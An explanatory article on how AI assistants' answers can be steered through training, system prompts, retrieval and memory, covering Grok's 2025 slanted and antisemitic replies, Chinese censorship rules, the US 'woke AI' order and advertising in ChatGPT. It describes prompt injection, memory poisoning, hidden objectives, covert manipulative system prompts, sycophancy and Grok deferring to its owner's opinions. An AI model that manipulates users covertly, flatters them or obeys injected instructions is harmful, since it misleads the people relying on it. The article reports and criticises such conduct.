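# Manipulation of AI assistants for propaganda, advertising and deception, and the risk of a backlash against relying on AI

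## How an AI assistant forms an answer, and who could steer it

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that people consult for answers, advice or help with a task. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that more than one billion people a week were using ChatGPT by the end of August 2026. Earlier that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Gemini had passed one billion monthly users (New Vision, *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*, 2026). Both figures are the companies' own, and an unknown number of people are counted in both. People ask assistants what to buy, whom to believe and how to vote, so anyone who can manipulate the answers gains influence over a very large number of people at once. One argument holds that exposure of such manipulation would turn the public against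 relying on AI in general, including on assistants that deserve trust, so the damage might outlast the manipulation itself.

### Where an answer can bend

A student with $800 to spend might ask an assistant which laptop to buy for university. The assistant runs on a language model. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the business that deploys the assistant is the operator. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but an electronics shop might run a chat window on its website with a model rented from another company.

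The model produces its reply one fragment at a time, each roughly a word long. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next fragment, given all the text so far, and the software picks a likely one. The reply therefore depends on the model's internal numbers, which were fixed in training, and on that text. The student typed one sentence of the text. The rest can include standing instructions from the operator (the system prompt), notes from the student's earlier conversations (memory), and web pages the software has just fetched (retrieval). Someone who wanted the answer to favour a particular laptop could try to influence any of these, or the training itself.

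In training, the model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and the developer then shapes its behaviour with examples and ratings, a stage called post-training. The trained model already has leanings, about laptops for example, and looking things up does not erase them. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists the factors that decide which products ChatGPT shows, and one is the response the model generates before it considers any new search results. The developer controls training. A government can influence it through the developer, by law or by pressure, and there is precedent for states reshaping chatbots. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes writes in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that in 2017 two chatbots in China, Microsoft's XiaoBing and Turing Robot's BabyQ, went offline for changes meant to stop them making negative remarks about the Communist Party.

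Outsiders have a harder time influencing training, though they can publish text in the hope that developers will collect it. A more ambitious outsider, or a disloyal employee, could tamper with the model while the developer is building it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped produce, notes that researchers have already trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. It is unclear whether anyone could do this to a real product, and some of the researchers the report cites expect ordinary security measures to be enough to prevent it.

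Steering a model through the system prompt takes no such skill. The operator writes the prompt in plain language, and the student usually never sees it. The electronics shop could add a line telling the model to prefer the shop's own brand, and nothing in the reply would have to reveal it. When researchers uncovered the hidden rules behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote in *Can You Trust AI?* (2023) that the rules were largely benign but could change at any time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. To make a model pursue a covert goal in conversation, the researchers simply wrote the goal into the system prompt. In one version they also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques.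 In another they kept the covert goal but told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

Retrieval gives the most people a chance to influence an answer. For shopping questions, ChatGPT uses prices and descriptions from merchants and other data suppliers, and it summarises public website reviews, which OpenAI does not verify. So a laptop's seller writes some of the material the assistant uses to give advice about that laptop. A page can also contain text worded as an instruction to the model, a trick called prompt injection, which can work because the model receives instructions and evidence in the same stream of text. The developer decides how to rank the retrieved material, and users learn only what it chooses to publish about the ranking. OpenAI wrote in an earlier version of its help page that partnerships did not influence the product results. In the later version, it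 dropped that assurance but kept the statement that the results are not ads. The deletion does not prove that partnerships now influence the results, but users have no way to find out whether they do.

Memory is the most personal of the four. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may leave clown outfits out of its dog costume suggestions if the user has said they dislike clowns. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* describes buyer's guides that build on a person's past conversations. Most of this is convenient for the user. If the student once mentioned editing video, the assistant can rule out computers that would handle it poorly. The user supplies the facts, but the developer decides what to keep and how to use it. Anyone steering the answer could use the same notes to work out which reasons are likely to persuade this student. An outsider who got a sentence into memory, for instance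 through a web page, could influence answers long after the page was gone.

How many people a change affects depends on where it is made. A change to the training affects everyone who uses the model, whichever operator they reach it through. A change to the system prompt affects only the users of one deployment. A planted web page affects only answers to questions that bring it up in a search, and a false entry in the assistant's memory affects one person.

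### Steering, manipulation and plain mistakes

Steering means making an assistant's answers favour a product, view or claim for the benefit of someone other than the user. This definition includes much ordinary commerce. Most customers would expect a shop's chat assistant to put the shop's own brand first, as they would expect a sales clerk to.

Manipulation is a narrower term, which Bengio and colleagues describe as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments to bring people to beliefs they authentically endorse. They also report that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. The distinction can be hard to draw when an assistant says only true things. Suppose a manufacturer secretly pays for a favourable answer, and the assistant truthfully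 tells the student that the manufacturer's laptop has an all-day battery and a bright screen. The student could check both statements, but could not tell from the answer that a rival laptop with the same battery costs $100 less, or that anybody had paid for the omission.

Akbulut and colleagues hold that rational persuasion requires transparent goals as well as sound evidence, so true reasons alone would not make this rational persuasion. Manipulation, as they define it, bypasses a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. This stricter standard seems right for assistants, because people consult them to avoid surveying the market themselves and are then especially unlikely to notice an omission.

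Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. A student who would have been equally happy with either laptop has lost nothing by the purchase, but someone has still subverted the student's judgement. By their reading, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and buying a slightly worse laptop would be unlikely to meet that threshold. But they observe that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and across a billion users the total could be considerable.

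Assistants also recommend the wrong laptop by accident. OpenAI concedes that the model sometimes misreads what a person wants and that listed prices can lag behind the merchant's. Steering consistently favours one brand, and some accidental errors do too, although most might be expected to help different brands at different times. If the training text happens to discuss one brand far more than its rivals, for example, the model may favour that brand. Schneier and Sanders noted that a skewed political answer might likewise reflect the owner's opinions, a candidate's money, or just the views of the people whose writing went into the training data. A consistent slant is therefore good evidence that something is tilting the answers, but it doesn't reliably show who caused it or whether it was deliberate.

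Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. People like to hear that they are right, so this training can reward a model for agreeing with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. It can mislead as badly as steering does, but its direction depends on the user. Two students with opposite opinions of Apple would each hear their own opinion back from a sycophantic assistant, while a steered assistant would push both of them the same way. The distinction is less clear when a developer tunes its product for engagement, because agreeable answers then serve the developer's interest in keeping people talking. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

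### Trust, reliance and dependence

How people would react to discovering that someone had steered their assistant depends on whether they trusted it, relied on it, or both. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on its answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, point out that people may have to rely on a system they think little of. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found this pattern in interviews with graduate students, who trusted human teachers more but turned to AI more often because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," said one student, who also thought it terrible at mathematics. The study included only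 eight students, so it shows that this pattern exists but not how common it is.

Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the errors when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard distinguishes relying on someone from trusting them. A client can sensibly rely on a slapdash tax adviser whose boss audits all his work, without trusting him. We feel betrayed when a trusted person fails us, but only disappointed when a parachute does. Pritchard groups generative AI with devices, closer to a thermometer than to a liar, because in his view it does not believe anything it presents. Covert steering complicates this because a person is involved. If a landlord secretly sets a thermometer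 to read two degrees warm, the landlord has betrayed the tenants, even though the thermometer has not. People might forgive an assistant many unintended errors and still be furious about one paid-for answer.

Pritchard also denies that reliability is enough. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100, but very nearly fails each time, is statistically reliable, but no one should trust it. An AI assistant could be similar if its answers are good now but a single edit to the system prompt could spoil them.

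Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off yet have no workable alternative, so the test is whether it could reverse the arrangement in practice. Other researchers use the word differently. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, it means only that a tool has become part of someone's routine because it is useful, which need not be a problem. A questionnaire reviewed in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) measures dependency by preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal, much as one would measure an addiction. Neither of these two definitions establishes whether people could leave an assistant they had stopped trusting, which depends on how hard it would be to do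 without it.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to give up language models by asking heavy users in South Korea to go without them for four working days. The ten whose diaries they analysed put off or abandoned tasks and found ordinary web searches laborious. Some also enjoyed the work more and felt that it was their own. But several thought that abstaining put them at a disadvantage; "you're the only one losing out if you don't," one said of using the tools. The researchers had picked people who already scored as dependent, so the study shows what dependence is like but not how common it is. One participant who wanted a second opinion would sooner switch from ChatGPT to Grok than ask another person. Someone like that could leave a steered assistant for another and remain just as dependent on assistants.

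### Two early warnings

Barnes's 2021 essay, published before ChatGPT existed and based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, sketches an "assistant bot" that combines these notions. The assistant gives correct and relevant help with daily life, on matters where the person knows the truth and can tell that the help is good. Because the help is good and the assistant sounds wise, the person begins to consult it on questions where they do not know the truth. By the time they expect it to be more reliable than their friends and let it filter the news, they are locked in to the product.

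An assistant's good record on questions people can check is weak grounds for trusting it on questions they can't. The record is evidence about the uncheckable answers only if the same forces shape both, and anyone steering an assistant has good reason not to tamper with the checkable ones. The student will find out within a day whether the laptop runs the software, but may never find out which candidate is more honest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the related point that uncritical agreement is harder to detect on life choices and ethical judgements, where no benchmark exists for a correct answer, and may matter more there.

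Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up". She noted that short attempts at political persuasion barely work, and that evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. But existing persuasion is limited by how few hours of personal contact it involves. An assistant that someone consults every day has many more, so its influence might be closer to that of an opinionated spouse than that of an advertisement. In her account, nobody has to intend the manipulation, because training on naive customer feedback would by itself produce assistants that supply compelling arguments for whatever the user already thinks.

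The first half of the sketch now describes ordinary life. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is a running total, so it could only rise. People can use an assistant more without deferring to it more, and these figures don't measure how often they let it settle a question that they cannot check.

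Writing for newspapers in July 2023, Schneier and Sanders worried less about how persuasive AI assistants might become than about whose interests they served. They argued that people who depend on an assistant to plan trips or negotiate for them need to know that it is not "secretly working for someone else". They expected developers to largely stop assistants from making up facts within a few years, but they did not expect divided loyalty to be fixed, because companies were spending enormous sums on training, giving the product away, and would have to earn the money back. A chatbot asked to plan a holiday might pick the hotel chain that paid its maker a kickback, and one asked about politics might favour a candidate who had paid. Both examples were hypothetical. The real case of self-interest they cited was minor. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, readily criticised other technology giants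 but replied that it did not know when asked whether Amazon was a monopoly. OpenAI has since begun selling advertisements in ChatGPT, which it says are labelled and do not influence the answers.

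## Political steering through instructions and training

In 2025, political steering of the kind Schneier and Sanders had imagined occurred in Grok, although nobody was known to have paid for it and the most likely beneficiary was Grok's owner. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and runs it on his social network, X, where people can tag the bot in a post and get a public reply. Between February and July that year, Grok's political answers caused four public controversies, and each time outsiders worked out at least part of what had happened.

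### How an owner builds in a slant

The quickest way to steer a model politically is to add a line to its system prompt. Training has already made the model likely to follow such lines, so it doesn't need retraining. The change takes effect from the next conversation, and the owner can undo it just as fast. The line can be narrow enough to cover only one named person. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, that one sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. But the instruction is readable text, and a model will often repeat it to a user who asks. The model also reads it before every question, including many its writer never thought about, so a vague phrase can have unintended effects.

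An owner can also choose what the assistant reads. A line in the prompt might tell the model to distrust certain newspapers, or the search software might remove them from the results before the model receives them. Filtering the results takes effect as quickly as editing the prompt and can target a single writer. It is harder to detect because users see only the pages an answer cites, and the model receives no instruction that it could reveal. Someone would have to run the same search elsewhere and compare the results to find what was missing. Filtering also makes answers on unrelated matters worse when an excluded newspaper has the only good report.

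Post-training is slower than changing instructions and might take days or weeks. To make an assistant favour lower taxes, an owner's staff could collect questions about taxation, have the model write several answers to each, and have people or another model score the answers by how well they fit that view. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. No instruction in the product states the slant, so outsiders have to infer it from the answers, as they do when testing a model for hidden objectives. It is also difficult to limit what the model learns. A model trained on slanted answers about tax could become slanted on healthcare too, or pick up something else the favoured answers had in common, such as a sneering tone.

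The training examples can themselves be bad. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

### Four episodes at Grok

In February 2025, within days of the release of Grok 3, an X user asked the bot to print all the instructions it followed when naming the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. According to eWeek, they included a rule to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and wrote that Musk was not involved. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone, Fortune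 (2025) reported. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

This is an unusually clear case of steering because the instruction covered one subject, protected the company's owner and a political ally, and told the model to discard evidence because of the conclusion it supported. Nobody outside xAI can check Babuschkin's account of who wrote it. Even if his account is accurate, a single employee could change Grok's answers to all users about the company's owner. Users discovered the instruction because xAI let them see the prompt, a choice Babuschkin defended at the time.

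On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide, though Musk and President Trump had both been promoting the claim. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which it said "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted by IT-Online. Whoever made the change presumably wanted Grok to support the claim, but in the baseball reply that Czopek quotes, Grok called it "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as imagined. The model seems to have followed the instruction to raise the subject while still drawing on what it had learned about it.

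People noticed because the replies were plainly irrelevant. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from editing them without review. That same week, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

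The July episode began with a deliberate edit by xAI. In June Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Over the 4 July weekend xAI changed the published prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that by the morning of 8 July users were complaining of a renewed lurch to the right. That day Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism", recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended the bot's replies that evening.

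Musk first blamed the posts on Grok being too compliant with users. xAI later traced them to an update late on 7 July that had brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of these instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the update also caused Grok to draw on existing X posts even when they contained extremist views. xAI apologised, removed the code and published a new prompt.

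The programmer Simon Willison, who collects system prompts on his blog, looked for the blamed sentence in the prompts xAI had made public and could not find it. He notes in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* that xAI was updating its GitHub page by hand, so two months after the company promised openness, the published text was not the text Grok was running on. Willison also quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt was the whole cause, because small prompt changes do not make other companies' models talk like Nazis. A few sentences in the prompt may have set off behaviour that better training would have prevented.

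By July, Musk was losing patience with prompts. He wrote on the 12th that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both extremes, and that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post, in which he put his hopes in the next underlying model. If an owner moves a slant from the prompt into training, outsiders lose the kind of text that revealed the slant in February.

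Nobody seems to have planned the fourth episode. Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and users soon noticed it looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025, *Grok*) tested this by asking which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanding a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison with a table instead.

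Willison found nothing in the prompt or the search instructions that mentioned Musk. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it identified itself as xAI's product and could identify Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction, which Willison (2025) copied from GitHub, that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An assistant can therefore lean towards its owner's views without anyone having told it to. Willison could detect this because xAI displayed the search record, without which he would have seen only Grok's one-word answer.

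### How far the instructions moved Grok's answers

People noticed each of these episodes because some reply looked strange. To see how more ordinary answers changed, The New York Times repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from an opinion survey, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and several results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it replied that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

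By 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*. A few sentences in a prompt did not make Grok uniformly conservative, if that was xAI's aim, but they could be effective on a single point. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

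The Times also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant, because a slant absorbed from X during training should have appeared in both versions. But the reporters could recreate only the prompts they knew about, and in July xAI had been running at least one set it had not published.

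### The 2026 elections

Before the 2026 American midterm elections, a research group called Convovo ran a cruder test on newer models. On 21 October it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governorships, three times per race. The models could search the web, and Convovo required them to give one name without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), an article for a Taiwanese news site, reports from the published data that among answers naming a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Those percentages exclude refusals, which made up about a quarter of all answers. With all answers counted, GPT recommended Democrats in 75% of its answers and Grok recommended Republicans in 66%.

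These results do not show that either company intended them. GPT's picks were more lopsided than Grok's, and Convovo had found no instruction that would explain this. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Search may therefore have contributed to Grok's picks, but the researchers made both changes at once, so the test cannot isolate its effect. Most voters would not have received these recommendations, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. OpenAI also objected that a test run through its programming interface did not represent what people experience in ChatGPT. The results matter more for products that other companies build on these models, whose users may never learn which model is answering.

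Convovo had added no system prompt, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. The extra text may be harmless. Willison found in 2025 that OpenAI was also adding hidden text to GPT-5 requests, including the current date. xAI may also have published the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment of AI companies, lists prompts for Grok's programming interface among those on xAI's GitHub page. It found no such openness at Google DeepMind or Meta. In April 2026, however, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major laboratory publishing the system prompts of its chat products. The two accounts conflict, and a voter would have trouble finding out what instructions Grok runs on.

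### China's rules on what models may answer

xAI's owner decided what slant was acceptable at the company, while in China the state decides this for every developer that serves the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms national unity. Services able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

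A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 sets numerical targets for this. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore cannot comply by blocking politics altogether, because the assistant has to give acceptable answers about the Chinese system.

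In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused roughly a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Slanted answers, unlike refusals, give the user no sign that something is missing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. This fits what Pan and Xu found, but independent replication would be useful because the Center works for a government that competes with China in AI. Deliberate post-training is probably not the only cause, since Chinese models also learn from text that censors and state media have shaped.

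China's rules protect the government that wrote them from criticism. Supporters can argue that a service with hundreds of millions of users resembles a broadcaster, which most states regulate, and that the same measures prohibit ethnic hatred, discrimination and false information. But a student in Chengdu who asks about the Tiananmen Square massacre has no way to appeal. China publishes the general rules, including the duty to uphold socialist values, but the student cannot tell from them which facts a particular answer has left out.

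### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

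The case for the order is that the government, like any customer, may decide what to buy. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, and a civil servant researching a policy has good reason to want an assistant without an agenda. The order also cites a real failure, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders. Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in early 2024 after it produced such images.

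Critics object that the order is itself partisan. It names dogmas of the left and none of the right, so a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to correct only left-wing bias. "Woke" and "dogma" are also hard to test for, which gives officials considerable discretion in deciding whether a model complies. Since developers generally sell the government much the same model they sell everyone else, a procurement rule could also affect the answers private citizens get.

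The White House's Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance in December 2025 that is milder than the order's title and is, in practice, mostly a disclosure rule. Agencies must obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also request more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. The order itself had allowed companies to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions and specifications, and had told officials to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If an agency used the guidance to demand particular political answers, it would be doing roughly what the order accuses developers of doing.

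### What neutrality could mean

Musk describes Grok as politically neutral, and the American order requires neutrality, but no way of answering a contested question satisfies everyone. In May, Grok refused to answer the question about political violence, which took no side but was of little use to anyone who wanted to know. An answer that gave both parties equal space would please people who think of neutrality as balance, but it would be misleading if the evidence shows that one side's violence has killed more people. Following the evidence requires deciding what counts as political violence and which studies to believe, and the side that comes out worse will dispute those decisions. The developer has to choose an approach, and leaving the answer to whatever the training text happened to contain is a careless way of choosing.

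Tests of neutrality involve the same choices. The Times scored Grok's positions on survey questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a model matched requests from opposite sides, such as for essays defending each party's health policy, and compares how willingly and how well it helps. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on this test, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both results could be right, because an assistant could write excellent essays for both parties and still take a conservative line when asked for its own view. Convovo's question instead measured what a model does when the user forbids it to stay neutral.

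Some policy is unavoidable, so it makes more sense to ask whether users can find out what it is. A published prompt helps only if it is the one in use, and xAI's was not in July 2025. The prompt also doesn't show how the search software filters results or how answers are scored in post-training, so an open developer would have to publish those rules too, with the dates of any changes. Even then, few people would read them. xAI's line about politically incorrect claims was public on GitHub from the start, but most people who saw the replies on X had probably never looked there.

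A stricter test of an instruction is whether it would still work if the assistant disclosed it in the answer. In August 2026 Willison reproduced a passage from the published prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about a dispute in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. US export controls had led the company to suspend two of its models for about three weeks that June. The passage instructs Claude to confirm this if asked, give a fair account without personal opinions, and refer people to Anthropic's own statement. A sceptic might well object to the referral, but Claude could disclose the whole instruction and still follow it. Grok's February rule, which left out every source accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, would have failed this test because the omission would have protected neither man if each reply had disclosed it.

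## Advertising in and around assistants' answers

Advertisers have been able to buy space in ChatGPT since February 2026, whereas there is no evidence that anyone paid for the slant in Grok's answers. How much this advertising matters to a user depends on how much the payment influences the answer.

### Four ways to promote a laptop

A manufacturer that wants the student with $800 to choose its laptop could buy a labelled ad, which separate software would add below the assistant's answer without changing the answer itself. It could instead buy first place in the assistant's list of recommended laptops. The student would still see the rivals, but the order would depend on who paid as well as which laptop is best.

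The manufacturer could also pay to have the assistant praise the laptop in the text of its answer. An honest operator would label the recommendation as sponsored. Without that label, the promotion is undisclosed. The assistant could also promote the laptop without mentioning it, by leaving out a cheaper rival.

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, describe how a company might build promotion into an assistant's answers. When a question arrives, the software requests ordinary information and sponsors' material at the same time, perhaps after a quick auction. The model then writes a single reply using both. The method could also be used outside shopping. A coding assistant could build a program with a sponsor's paid software where a free alternative would do, and a research assistant could favour the journals of a publisher that had paid.

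Readers learn to skip banner ads because they have their own place on the screen, and blocking software can often recognise where they come from. When a promotional sentence is mixed in with an assistant's advice, readers have to read it to find out whether it was worth reading. Such sentences are also harder for software to remove because the wording changes with every conversation, but Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, cite a detector that identified generated ads with few mistakes. That detector looked for ad text inserted into answers, though, and no filter can restore a competing product that the assistant never mentioned.

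Wu and Bao also warn that promotion written into an assistant's answers could continue after the advertising contract ends. If some of the answers that people rate for training contained unlabelled paid recommendations, a later model could learn to favour the brand.

Advertising now also appears in the tools that AI agents use to look things up or carry out tasks. *Ads for Agents* (2026) set out to measure this advertising. These ads reach the agent first, so the user may see only what the agent does with them.

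### How an ad reaches a conversation

ChatGPT's ads appear in labelled boxes, separate from the answer. At launch, OpenAI matched them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers write a "context hint" of up to 280 characters in ordinary language, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). The hint takes the place of the keywords they bid on in web search. A language model then uses several messages together to infer what the user wants, and runs the auction, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

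OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the ads are sold through a relevance-weighted second-price auction and recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. In the textbook version of this auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. If a games retailer bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 and a laptop maker bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, their weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.7. The laptop maker wins and pays about $2.22 per click, which is just enough to match the retailer's weighted bid. A less relevant advertiser can still win, but it has to pay much more per click.

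A company selling ads can learn much more from a conversation than from a search. A search may reveal that somebody wants a hotel, whereas a conversation may also reveal the family's budget and that they dislike long flights. OpenAI says that advertisers never see the chats and receive only totals of views and clicks. An advertiser can still infer something about a person who clicks, because it knows which conversations it asked to appear in. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that by the end of August 2026 OpenAI was promising to ask users before personalising ads. If they declined, it would use only the current topic, their rough location and their type of device.

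### ChatGPT's ads from January to October 2026

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, according to *Artificial Influence* (Burch, 2026). A small group of brands agreed to spend at least $200,000 each, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports, and the first test began in the United States on 9 February. Logged-in adults saw ads if they used the free tier or Go, the cheapest subscription, but not if they had a more expensive subscription. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

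OpenAI published five principles for advertising. Ads should support wide access to AI, and they should not influence answers. Advertisers should not get users' conversations. Users should be able to switch off personalisation and always have some way to avoid ads. Finally, OpenAI said it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would put users' trust ahead of revenue. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, objects that these principles describe OpenAI's present approach and do not bind it in future. The objection is not quite fair, because OpenAI's February post lists independent answers under the heading "What will always remain true". But the promise is voluntary, and the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether such safeguards will hold once advertising is central to the business.

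OpenAI has already changed its rules on advertising and sensitive subjects. In February it said that ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. By 12 August it was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. This may be consistent with the February promise, which restricted where ads could appear rather than who could advertise. A diet company's ad could appear below a question about breakfast, but the person asking might have an eating disorder. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, that a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. By October OpenAI was publicising good results for WeightWatchers. It said that its software also checks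 conversations for signs of emotional vulnerability before placing an ad.

OpenAI then tried new ad formats. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a test that put several advertisers in one box. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a picture ad that would at first appear while users waited for ChatGPT to generate an image. Schwartz's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (2026) reports that at the end of that month OpenAI introduced a wider standard ad and let all advertisers try ads with several images. By then, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

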